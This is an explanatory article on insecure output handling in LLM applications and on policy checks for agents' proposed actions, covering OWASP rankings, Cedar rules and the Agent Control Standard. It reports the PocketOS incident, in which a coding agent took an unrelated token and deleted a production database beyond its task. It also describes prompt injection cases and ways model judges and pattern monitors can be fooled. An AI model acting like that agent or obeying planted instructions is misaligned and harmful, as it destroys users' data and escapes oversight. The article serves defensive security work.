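# Insecure output handling in LLM applications: what policy checks on model-proposed actions cover and what they leave unvalidated

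## What insecure output handling is

Insecure output handling is a security weakness in software that uses large language models (LLMs). It arises when a program passes a model's output to another component, such as a database, web browser or command line, without first making sure the text is safe there. The component may then treat part of the text as an instruction and carry it out. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, included the weakness in its 2023 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications and has since renamed it "improper output handling".

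A language-model application is any program that sends text to a model and does something with the reply. In a shop's support assistant, for example, the software combines a customer's message with the developers' instructions and perhaps some order records, then sends all of it to the model as one stretch of text. In the simplest case, the software only displays the text the model generates in a chat window.

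Many applications also give the model tools. A tool is an ordinary function in the shop's software, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions with given arguments. The model only generates the request, and the surrounding software carries it out. An agent is an application that does this in a loop. The model requests a tool call, receives the result and generates the next request, often with no person approving the steps. Model output means everything the model generates, including replies, code, database queries and tool calls.

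A consumer is the program, data store, model or person that receives a model's output next. A consumer usually has a point where the text takes effect, which security engineers call a sink. A database engine is a sink for queries, a command shell is a sink for commands, and a browser page is a sink for markup and scripts.

Much of the worry about insecure output handling comes from prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its intended task. A user can type it, or somebody can hide it in a web page, an email or a document that the model later processes. Respan (2026), a vendor's guide to the OWASP list, attributes the problem to models receiving the developers' instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them.

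### One apostrophe, two sinks

Suppose the support assistant processes an email and extracts the sender's name, O'Brien, so that the shop's software can find the account. The software builds a query in SQL, the language that most databases use, by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

In SQL, a single quotation mark opens a piece of text and the next one closes it. The database therefore reads the name as `O`, finds `Brien'` where it expects more SQL, and returns an error. Part of the value has ended up where the database interprets text as commands, and if that part had been valid SQL, the database could have run it. The error here is accidental, but SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, uses the same mechanism.

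Validation, sanitization and output encoding are different ways to handle the name O'Brien, though people often use the terms loosely. Validation tests a value against a rule and rejects it if it fails. A rule that permits only letters would reject a real customer's name. If the rule also permits apostrophes, it correctly accepts the name, but the apostrophe still breaks the query. Sanitization changes the value by removing characters that might cause trouble. The result here is OBrien, which causes no error but matches no account.

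Output encoding keeps the name but rewrites it so that one particular sink treats it as data. In standard SQL, this means doubling the apostrophe, so that the database parses `'O''Brien'` as the seven characters of the real name. A parameterized query is better still. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name (`WHERE name = ?`) and sends the name separately. The database parses the command without the name, so nothing in the name can change the command.

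The same name also breaks a form field on a web page if the field's code is `<input value='O'Brien'>`. The browser ends the value at the second quotation mark, so the customer sees a field containing only the letter O. Encoding fixes this too, but with a different code for the apostrophe. HTML, the markup language of web pages, uses `&#39;`, so the browser displays `O&#39;Brien` as O'Brien.

Neither fix works in place of the other. Text escaped for SQL shows up on the page with two apostrophes or breaks the field again, and text escaped for HTML matches no record in the database. So no text is safe in general. A program can encode text correctly only once it knows where the text is going, so the encoding has to happen close to the sink. A filter next to the model runs too early to do this, because it inspects replies before anyone has decided what to do with them.

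### OWASP's definition and remedies

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the weakness as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before those outputs pass to other components. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functionality, because whoever writes the prompt can steer the output. Its examples include output that goes straight into a command shell, output that a browser interprets as script, queries that a database runs without parameterization, and output used in file paths or email templates.

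Most of the remedies are ordinary web security measures applied to model output. OWASP tells developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate its responses before they reach backend functions. It also recommends encoding output for its destination and using parameterized queries in every database operation that involves model output. A Content Security Policy, a site's rules for which scripts the browser may run, limits the damage when encoding fails. The last remedy is logging and monitoring to catch unusual output that may point to an attack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise lists validation and context-aware encoding as separate controls, which fits the apostrophe example, where output can pass one and still fail the other.

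Parameterized queries protect a command that a programmer wrote from a value that somebody else supplied. In many language model applications, however, the model writes the whole command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature turns requests into database queries, and a user asks for a query that deletes every table, which the software runs. That query could be correctly quoted, and parameterization would not stop it because the harm comes from the command itself rather than from a value inserted into it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre therefore advises against executing model-written SQL directly and recommends strict query builders, which assemble queries from approved parts.

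In such cases, a developer needs to judge what the output would do as well as check its text. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Steve Wilson, founder of the OWASP list and chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, recommends a policy enforcement point between the model and anything downstream. This layer allows, denies or escalates each action the model proposes.

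### The argument in premises

The case for taking the weakness seriously is short enough to set out in full:

1. Outsiders can influence what a model outputs.
2. A consumer acts on that output with the consumer's own authority.
3. Nothing checks the output in between.
4. Therefore outsiders can borrow the consumer's authority.

Authority here means what a component has permission to do. A customer of the shop may see one account, but the shop's software connects to the database with credentials that can probably read all of them. If the customer's words shape a query and the software runs it, the query runs with the software's permissions, not the customer's. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

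OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection gives an example of the second premise, in a passage that NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) reproduces. An attacker plants text in a support ticket, a feedback form or an issue tracker, where almost anyone can write. An employee's model later processes the text and uses the employee's "elevated credentials" to copy out repositories or dump databases that the attacker could not have opened.

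The third premise is about how developers build applications, and it is false of well-built ones but true of some others. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a graphical front end for ChatGPT whose developers validated users' input but did not properly validate the model's output. The result was cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider insert a script into a page, which the browser then runs.

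People who are optimistic about models tend to dispute the first premise, arguing that developers keep making models more resistant to manipulation, so outsiders may soon have too little influence to worry about. Practitioners who spoke to the security company ReversingLabs were unconvinced. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo argued that because instructions and data share one channel, defenses lower the probability of a successful injection but none brings it to zero. Wilson granted that the leading developers are making their models more resistant, but said that attackers are improving their techniques faster. These are judgments from people in the security business, not measured rates, and Wilson's claim about relative speed could turn out to be wrong.

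The argument holds even if Wilson is wrong, because an attacker can usually try more than once. If a model gives way to one attempt in a thousand, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a good monitor would detect someone making a thousand of them, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate is a weak guarantee for a public-facing system.

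O'Brien influenced the support assistant's output without manipulating the model. The model copied the name from the email, as it was supposed to, and a more capable model would copy it more reliably. Any application that summarizes, translates, quotes or extracts text will carry characters written by strangers from its input to its output, and making the model resistant to manipulation doesn't prevent that.

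The damage does not require an outsider, because a model can write a faulty query or a wrong file path on its own. It can also invent the name of a software package, and OWASP's 2025 entry warns that a developer may then download malware published under that name. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives a milder case, in which a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist and an engineer loses three hours looking for it. With mistakes like these, the second and third premises are enough for harm without the first.

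An outsider can use more of an application's authority when the application accepts a wider range of output from the model. If the shop's software accepts only a whole number from one to five, a successful prompt injection can change a customer's star rating and little else. If the software accepts a shell command, the outsider may be able to do anything the shell can do. Strict validation therefore works very well where it is possible, but it helps little with free text and code, which have no short list of acceptable values.

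### Neighbouring weaknesses

Three other entries on OWASP's list overlap with this one, and news reports often treat them as the same problem. Each can occur in the support assistant without the others. The last column gives each entry's number in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions, taken from Respan's comparison.

| Weakness | Where the fault lies | In the support assistant | Number on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
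| Insecure or improper output handling | In the step between model output and a sink | The software pastes a reply into a web page without encoding it | 2, 5, 10 |
| Prompt injection | In how input changes the model's behaviour | Text in a customer's email diverts the model from answering it | 1, 1, 1 |
| Excessive agency | In the tools, permissions or independence that developers gave the model | The assistant can delete accounts, though it only ever needs to look them up | 8, 6, 3 |
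| Overreliance, now misinformation | In a person or process that accepts a wrong answer | Staff pay a refund because the model misstated the deadline | 9, 9, 7 |

Prompt injection is a common cause of output-handling failures, but each can occur without the other. If a chat window encodes its text properly, an injected instruction may produce nothing worse than a rude reply. The apostrophe in O'Brien's name breaks a query without any prompt injection. Overreliance concerns whether output is true, but an accurate reply can still contain characters that a browser will run as code.

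Older web security terms also distinguish between the entries. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched OWASP's 2025 risks to long-established types of software flaw. They paired prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, excessive agency with missing authorization, and improper output handling with what they call output-to-execution vulnerabilities. This last group includes missing or incorrect encoding. They found no direct counterpart for misinformation in the standard catalogue, since it stems from how models generate text and not from a coding mistake.

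Insecure output handling is hardest to distinguish from excessive agency. OWASP classifies the earlier example of a query that deletes every table as output handling because the software ran it without scrutiny, but the deletion would also have failed if the database account had lacked permission to delete. Both diagnoses are correct, and each suggests a different fix. The overlap matters in practice because rules about permitted actions can stop the deletion but may not address an unencoded reply on a web page.

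### From second place to tenth

OWASP's 2023 list ranked insecure output handling second, as LLM02. The next edition, dated November 2024, renamed it and ranked it fifth, as LLM05:2025. The edition released in August 2026 ranks it last, as LLM10:2026 (OWASP, 2026). No other risk fell as far between the last two editions.

Earlier editions ranked entries by practitioners' votes alone, but the 2026 edition also uses incident data. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort by type. Votes count for three quarters of the final ranking and incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they did not want one noisy year of data to overrule the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data can still move an entry when it differs sharply from the votes.

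The entry fell in rank even though, according to Invicti, it now also covers command-line terminals and code editors that act on control codes hidden in text, and programs that can leak data by automatically fetching links or images named in model output. Respan says it also covers insecure code written by coding assistants. Invicti attributes the lower rank to the risks above it becoming more urgent. Advait Patel, a security engineer and creator of OWASP's DockSec tool, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation, calling the drop "a relative move on a crowded list."

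That explanation is sound, but it accounts for only part of the drop. Five entries overtook output handling between 2025 and 2026. Excessive agency, unbounded consumption (runaway computing costs) and misinformation all climbed, as Patel's account would predict. The other two, hidden context exposure and weaknesses in the databases that models search, each fell one place but still ranked above output handling, so their combined scores must have been higher. Practitioners may worry about output handling less than they did, or the incident records may contain fewer cases of it, or both.

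Neither possibility would mean that developers have solved the problem. A rank compares a risk with nine others but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Incident counts can also mislead. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP kept it first, arguing that heavy defensive work keeps clean cases out of public databases. Something similar might be true of output handling, because web developers have known its remedies for decades, but OWASP makes that argument only for prompt injection.

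Incidents are also hard to classify. When a planted instruction leads a model to produce a script and a browser runs it, someone could reasonably record the incident as prompt injection, improper output handling or plain cross-site scripting. A diagram in the 2026 edition reflects this overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes it as arranging the risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside and final harms at the centre. Improper output handling sits in the middle ring, among the amplifiers. It seldom starts an attack, but it can let a model's bad output cause the system to send out data or execute a command.

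### How often it appears among published flaws

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted flaws in the open-source software that developers use to build language-model applications, such as agent frameworks, chat interfaces, model servers and monitoring tools. They gathered 4,157 records from vulnerability databases, a bug-bounty platform and security companies, removed old, irrelevant and duplicate ones, and labelled the rest by hand. That left 529 flaws in 77 projects.

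The researchers classed 431 of the flaws, or 81.5%, as traditional ones that could occur in any software. Of the 98 specific to language models, 24 were failures to validate model output, which is 4.5% of the total. Eleven of the 24 let an outsider run code or commands, and five let an outsider alter database queries. Four allowed file manipulation, three led to cross-site scripting, and one let an outsider make the server send requests to other machines. These failures are a small share of the total, but many are serious because running code is among the worst outcomes in security. One of the code-execution cases was in LlamaIndex, a popular library for connecting models to data, which passed Python code from the model directly to a function that executes it.

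The 4.5% figure is a share of disclosed flaws, not the chance that a particular application has the weakness. It is skewed towards what bug hunters look for, since 348 of the 529 flaws came from the bug-bounty platform. It also leaves out private code, such as the code a company writes to connect a model to its own database, because flaws there would normally never reach a public vulnerability database. However, a single flaw in a shared library may affect every application that uses the vulnerable function, so the 24 entries could represent many exposed systems. Wang and colleagues scanned 63,243 publicly reachable services and found that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable flaw, but that result covers all types of flaw, with no separate figure for output handling.

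The study also covers only flaws that start with an attacker, since it lists each of the 24 under a heading of the form "prompt injection leads to" some result. The count excludes queries that fail because a model made a mistake or because a customer's name contains an apostrophe.

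## How a policy check on a proposed action works

In the LlamaIndex flaw, code passed from the model straight to a function that executed it. When the model's output is a request to do something, such as pay an invoice, send an email or delete a record, the policy layer that Wilson recommends checks the request against rules that people wrote beforehand. Until that check is complete, the request is only a proposed action and changes nothing outside the application.

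Security engineers split the layer into a decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a verdict, and an enforcement point, which intercepts the proposed action and applies the verdict. Both can run in the same program, but keeping them separate lets a company use the same rules with many agents. In Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, the application that hosts the agent is the enforcement point and a separate component is the decision point. According to the toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the decision component keeps no state between requests, so the application must send everything the rules need with each request.

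### One refund, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service for running agents called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a $450 refund through it. The model generates a tool call that names the refund function and gives the order number, 12345, and the amount, 450. The call uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step that evaluates a policy before a call runs, so developers who want a check have to add one.

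In AgentCore, the added checkpoint is a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the call and builds a structured request from it:

| Part of the request | Value in the example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who) | User 123, with the username "refund-agent" | The user's sign-in token |
| Action (what operation) | Process a refund | The tool name in the model's call |
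| Resource (on what) | The refund gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context (other facts) | Order 12345, amount 450 | The arguments in the model's call |

The last column shows which values the model could have got wrong. The sign-in token comes from the company's identity system, so a manipulated model can't use it to pose as another user. The order number and the amount come from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction and adds that rules can limit the model's arguments to allowed values even when the model produces unexpected ones.

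The decision point then compares the request with the rules. In this example, one rule permits the user "refund-agent" to process refunds when the amount is below 500 dollars. The request meets every condition, so the decision point allows it, and the gateway forwards the call to the refund tool. A request for exactly 500 dollars would fail the amount condition, and the gateway would block it.

AgentCore's rules produce only these two verdicts, but many policy layers have a third, which holds the action until a person approves or rejects it. The policy check doesn't ensure that the person reviews the request carefully.

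If the check denies an action, the tool doesn't run and the agent normally receives an error instead of a result. In sample code from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an agent tries to search for employees' Social Security numbers, and the error it receives includes the reason for the refusal. The model can use that reason to explain the refusal to the user or to propose a different action, which must also pass the check.

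Finally, the layer records the decision. AgentCore logs every verdict. Microsoft's toolkit logs each attempted call with its verdict and outcome, and cryptographically links each entry to the one before so that tampering can be detected. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a similar system that separates what a model proposes from what the host application authorizes. The paper lists failures that can't be traced to a particular tool call among its threats, so the system keeps replayable records. It claims no formal guarantee of safety.

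A record is also useful before the check starts blocking calls. In AgentCore's log-only mode, the decision point evaluates every call but the gateway blocks nothing. Developers can look through the log for legitimate refunds that the rules would have stopped, and correct the rules before they turn on enforcement.

### An invoice for 1.2 million dollars

The technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example in which an agent approves invoices for a company's purchasing department. The policy limits each invoice to $50,000, requires the vendor to be in an approved registry, and requires a person to approve anything above $10,000. An attacker's hidden instruction leads the model to propose approving a $1,200,000 invoice. The check compares that amount with the $50,000 limit, discards the action and notifies a person, so the payment system never receives a request.

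The published example gives only that result, but the same rules also determine what happens to smaller invoices. If Acme is in the registry, the outcomes are these:

| Proposed amount | Within the 50,000 limit? | Above the 10,000 threshold? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 dollars | Yes | No | The approval goes through with no person involved |
| 30,000 dollars | Yes | Yes | The approval waits for a person |
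| 1,200,000 dollars | No | Yes | The check rejects it |

The largest invoice also exceeds the threshold for human approval, but the limit takes precedence. The person who is notified of the attempt cannot approve it. This protects the company from a tired or deceived approver as well as from the model.

None of these outcomes depends on why the model proposed the invoice. The check compares the invoice amount with a limit and doesn't try to detect the hidden instruction, which an attacker can word in many ways. This makes the check dependable, but a fraudulent invoice for 8,000 dollars from an approved vendor still goes through, just as a genuine one would. The policy only caps the loss from each fraudulent invoice.

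The rule does not cap the total either. A hundred and fifty invoices of 8,000 dollars also add up to 1.2 million, and each would pass. O'Reilly mentions rate limits as another rule a policy can contain, and a company would need something similar here. Some products cannot connect one call with the next. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that its toolkit checked calls one at a time and did not yet detect harmful sequences of individually allowed calls.

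The comparison also requires an amount in a labelled field. If the model wrote "please approve the Acme invoice" in prose, other software would have to interpret the sentence, which in practice means another language model. O'Reilly therefore recommends that every consequential action be a tool call with typed arguments, so that the amount is a number and the vendor is an entry that software can look up. If an email asks the company to "wire them their balance", the model may extract the amount, but the check should compare it with the balance in the company's own accounts, not with a figure in the email.

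The O'Reilly article also proposes attaching permissions to single actions. A coding agent might summarize a file, write a program, run it and query company data in one session, so a fixed set of permissions for the whole session would have to be very broad. Under the proposal, the agent holds no dangerous credentials of its own and receives one only while it carries out an approved action. The article adds that a check can control whether the agent may run a program, but that other protection, such as an isolated environment with limited network access, is needed to control what the program does once it is running.

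### Cedar's rules

Developers write AgentCore's policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS created for authorization, the task of deciding who may do what. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids some set of requests. A simplified version of the refund rule looks like this:

`permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource) when { amount < 500 };`

Cedar combines policies in a fixed way. It denies a request that no policy matches, and a single matching forbid overrides any number of matching permits. Written as a formula:

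allow = (at least one permit matches) AND (no forbid matches)

Suppose the shop also has a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A refund of 300 dollars on a month-old order matches the permit policy but not the forbid policy, so Cedar allows it. If the order is four months old, both policies match and Cedar denies the refund. A refund of 700 dollars on a month-old order matches neither policy, and Cedar denies it even though no policy forbids it.

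The order of the policies makes no difference, because the formula depends only on whether matching policies exist. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so an administrator who moves one line can accidentally allow traffic that should be blocked.

Cedar has no loops, so evaluating a policy always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input. It also excludes operations that store or change information, so identical requests always receive the same verdict. This also means a policy can't keep a count from one request to the next. If the shop wants to allow three refunds a day per customer, another program has to keep the tally and include it in each request.

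These restrictions let software analyze policies mathematically before anyone uses them. AWS's analysis tool translates policies into logical formulas and can find mistakes such as a policy that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, or one that permits everything because it accepts both orders of fewer than 100 items and orders of 100 or more.

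The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the old version permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items but excludes limited-edition products. A developer changes the exclusion so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. The tool reports the new version as more permissive, but it can't determine whether the company wanted that or whether 200 is a sensible threshold.

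When a developer attaches policies to an AgentCore gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits. It also omits a tool from the list it gives the agent if the policies would deny every possible call to that tool. The main benefit of omitting these tools is probably fewer failed attempts, since the gateway would have denied the calls anyway, although AWS presents the omission as eliminating a class of risk.

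AgentCore supports only part of what Cedar can express. *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported, although AWS's article uses the 90-day refund rule as an example. Policies also can't use regular expressions, the usual notation for describing patterns in text, and can match text only with a simple wildcard. They can still easily check an amount or a customer tier, but checking the wording of an email is difficult.

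### Enforcement points in the Agent Control Standard

A gateway can check only the calls that travel through it, and an agent also does things that are not tool calls, such as saving notes for later or replying to a user. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to define all the places where an agent platform should let outside software step in. It calls these places hooks. At each hook, the platform pauses and sends a description of what is about to happen to a "guardian", the standard's name for the decision point. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which documents the design under the related name Agent Observability Standard, includes these:

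| Hook | When the platform pauses | Effect of a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trigger | After an event such as an email arrives, before the agent starts | The agent doesn't start |
| User message | Before a user's prompt reaches the agent | The agent doesn't process the prompt |
| Tool call request | After the arguments are ready, before the tool runs | The tool doesn't run |
| Tool call result | After the tool finishes, before the agent uses the result | The agent discards the result |
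| Knowledge retrieval | After a search, before the findings reach the model | The findings stay out of the model's input |
| Memory retrieval | Before stored memory enters the model's input | The memory stays out of the model's input |
| Memory store | Before the agent saves something | The memory stays unchanged |
| Agent response | Before a reply goes to the user | The user doesn't receive the reply |

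Only the hook before a tool call can prevent that tool's effects. If the guardian denies the result of a payment, the agent can't use the confirmation, but the money has already been sent.

The guardian can also return a third verdict, modify, which changes the action before it proceeds. In OWASP's sample code, an agent proposes a database query that would retrieve every column for every customer. The guardian replaces it with a query for the names and ID numbers of at most 100 customers, so the agent still gets some data but not every customer's full record.

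In another sample, a personal assistant receives an email about a new sign-in and proposes a text message to warn its user. The description sent to the guardian contains the phone number, the message, and the model's explanation that the email is urgent. The explanation may help someone who later reads the log, but it is weak evidence for the verdict, because anyone who manipulated the model into proposing the action may also have influenced the explanation.

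The first version of the standard, 0.1.0, came out on May 27, 2026. The launch statement from the Agent Control Standard names two coordinators, Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros, both of the agent-security company Zenity, and says that no single company owns the specification. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for another security company that contributed to the standard, describes a small mandatory core with optional additions. Besides the three verdicts in the launch statement, Fogel lists "ask", which refers the action for approval, and "defer", which postpones the decision. Version 0.1.0 leaves unclear what an agent should do after a deferral.

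OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* records that the standard has since become part of OWASP's generative AI security project. OWASP announced it among its new resources on September 2, 2026. A copy of the standard's introductory file describes version 0.1 as a public preview. The file schedules a sample guardian for version 1 and, for version 3, an extension of MCP to support denials and modifications.

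In June 2026 a contributor submitted early implementations of the standard, in the form of adapters that connect three existing agent platforms to a guardian (bar-capsule, 2026, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*). All 40 automated tests had passed, but Lambros reviewed the code and found that the adapters' messages didn't follow the standard's format. The tests had missed this because the sample guardian contained the same mistake. Two of the adapters also let an action proceed after any unrecognized verdict, so a misspelled denial would have worked as an approval.

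The contributor corrected both faults. When no decision arrives, for instance because the guardian has crashed, the revised adapters follow the standard's default, which is to let the action proceed and log that it did. A company can choose to block such actions instead, and Microsoft's toolkit blocks them by default. The standard's default may be reasonable for an agent that drafts text, because it keeps work moving, but it would be a poor choice for one that pays invoices.

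### Fixed rules or a model judge

The Agent Control Standard specifies how a platform consults a guardian, but the guardian could be a list of fixed rules or another language model. Developers disagree about which it should be.

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design record dated March 26, keeps language models out of the toolkit's allow-or-deny decision. A model's verdict can vary between runs and depends on the wording of its prompt. It also requires an available model service and takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while a fixed rule takes less than one. Fixed rules give results that engineers can reproduce, test and explain to an auditor.

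Speed is the least persuasive of these reasons, because an agent already waits for a model to generate every proposed action. Reproducibility matters more, because if a model judge approves an invoice one day and rejects an identical one the next, the company can't easily tell its auditors what its policy is.

O'Reilly objects on security grounds that a second model that evaluates whether an action looks dangerous has the same weakness as the first, since text in its input can manipulate it. An attacker now has to fool two models, but how much that helps depends on whether the same text fools both. If one attempt in a thousand fools each model and their failures are independent, one attempt in a million fools both. But if the text that fools the first model usually fools the second as well, the chance stays close to one in a thousand. An attacker can look for text that fools both, so the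 one-in-a-million figure is too optimistic.

Microsoft has also tested whether a model obeys safety rules placed in its prompt. It ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and the model violated policy in 26.67% of cases, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios. This is good evidence against relying on the agent's own instructions for enforcement. It is weaker evidence about how a separate judge would perform, since a judge has a narrower task and might do better.

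The argument for using a model as the judge is that some rules depend on meaning. The O'Reilly article concedes this, using the example of deciding whether an email is phishing. No list of permitted values can settle that, so the article leaves the judgement to a model and limits the damage from mistakes by keeping actions reversible and sending larger ones to a person. Similarly, the sample guardian in the adapters for the Agent Control Standard used fixed patterns to block destructive commands, but Lambros found several ways to write the same kind of deletion that the patterns missed. The contributor added more patterns, but a command language usually has other ways to write the same operation. A model might recognize an unfamiliar version by its purpose.

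*When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a model judge of this sort in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is an optional second agent that reviews requests to run tools before any person does. If it approves a request, the tool runs. If it denies the request or takes too long, the request goes to the human operator. A mistaken denial therefore takes a little of the operator's time, while a mistaken approval lets the action run without human review. The action still runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach.

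Several published designs combine models with fixed rules. In AWS's design, an administrator describes a rule in English, a model translates it into a Cedar policy, and software checks that the policy refers to real tools and contains no impossible conditions. The model plays no part in the later decisions to allow or block actions. It could still write a valid policy that differs from what the administrator meant, but a person can read and correct the policy before it takes effect.

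Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which is separate from the Agent Control Standard despite the shared initials, involves models more directly in the decision. Microsoft describes eight points at which the host application can request a verdict. Before each verdict, classifiers and model judges may add their findings to the request, and a rule engine then applies fixed rules to everything in it. The worked example needs no model, because its rule only checks an email's recipient and denies addresses outside the company. A rule against sending confidential plans could use a model judge's assessment of whether the message contains any. Other rules can depend on where the data came from.

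The rule engine always returns the same verdict for the same request. But if a rule denies every email that a judge labels confidential and allows the rest, the judge's label determines the verdict, and all the objections to model judges apply. The arrangement is safer when the judge can only add restrictions. For example, if a fixed rule blocks emails to outside recipients and the judge can block some of the rest, an attacker who fools the judge can still send only emails that the fixed rule allows.

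Fixed rules seem clearly better for checking amounts, recipients and customer identities, because ordinary code compares these perfectly and a model judge would add uncertainty. Rules about meaning are harder, and Microsoft acknowledges in its design record that its approach leaves such reasoning to the people who write policies or review logs. That works for a pattern somebody notices in last week's log but not for a phishing email the agent has to handle now, where a model judge inside fixed limits is probably better than no judgement at all.

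### The trust that the check removes

Without a policy layer, the shop's refund system pays out whenever the model generates a valid tool call. The policy layer blocks the refund unless the rules also permit the call.

With a policy check, an outsider who controls the model's output can use only the part of the refund system's authority that the rules leave open, which in AWS's example is refunds below 500 dollars. This limit doesn't depend on making the model harder to manipulate, and it applies to the model's own mistakes as well.

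Within those limits, the refund system relies on the model as much as before. If the model writes order 12346 where the customer meant 12345, the amount is still 450 dollars and the rule still permits the refund. A stricter rule could require that the order belong to the signed-in customer, but the model's call doesn't include the order's owner, so the shop's software would have to look that up and add it to the request. Even then, the rule would only establish that the refund is going to the right person. The refund system would still rely on the model for whether the goods were faulty, and the model probably took that from the customer's email.

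## What the guarantee depends on

A policy layer is meant to guarantee that a denied action never executes. This is easy to do, because the gateway doesn't forward denied calls. But the shop also wants to be sure that no refund it would have refused goes out, and blocking denied calls ensures that only under certain conditions.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, spell out the conditions for FORGE, their system for checking agents' actions against formal rules. They amount to four premises:

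1. Every relevant action reaches the check before it takes effect.
2. The facts that the check relies on are true.
3. The agent cannot alter the check or its rules.
4. The rules match what their owner meant.

If the first premise fails, an action takes effect without a verdict. If one of the others fails, the layer still returns a verdict, but it may be wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

Security engineers call the first premise complete mediation. It fails when an agent has another way to produce the same effect, even one that nobody knows about. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, kept with the cloud provider Railway.

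The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for an API token, a string that authenticates a program to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token and a volume's ID to Railway in a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data.

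A token meant for managing domains could delete any database in the account. Crane and Railway disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's explanation that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because Crane and Railway had direct knowledge of the credential and both describe a Railway token.

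Early reports also make the final loss look larger than it was. Crane wrote on Saturday that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy, and Gizmodo repeated this. Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's confirmation of the recovery to Sunday, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday.

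Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane made contact. The whole outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway had the customer's own backups, which appeared unavailable after the deletion, and separate off-site copies. Railway did not specify in its statements which of these it used to restore the data.

None of these accounts mentions a policy layer that evaluated the deletion, so the incident is not evidence that one failed. PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration, but those were instructions to the model. Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and Crane doesn't report whether they examined this one. The incident is still useful for asking which published controls would have reached the request:

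| Control | Likely effect on April 24 |
|---|---|
| Safety rules in the model's instructions | None. PocketOS had them, and the agent deleted the volume anyway |
| A policy gateway in front of approved Railway tools | None, because the request didn't use those tools |
| A check on every shell command | It would have intercepted the command, and could have blocked it if the rules recognized a deletion inside a web request |
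| A token limited to staging | Railway would have refused to delete a production volume |
| A confirmation at Railway's end that an agent can't complete | The deletion would have waited for a person |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | The deletion would have gone ahead, but PocketOS could have undone it |

The second row matters most for policy layers. PocketOS could have put a flawless gateway in front of Railway's tools and still lost the database, because the agent could use the token to bypass the gateway. O'Reilly's proposal that an agent should hold no dangerous credentials of its own is aimed at this problem.

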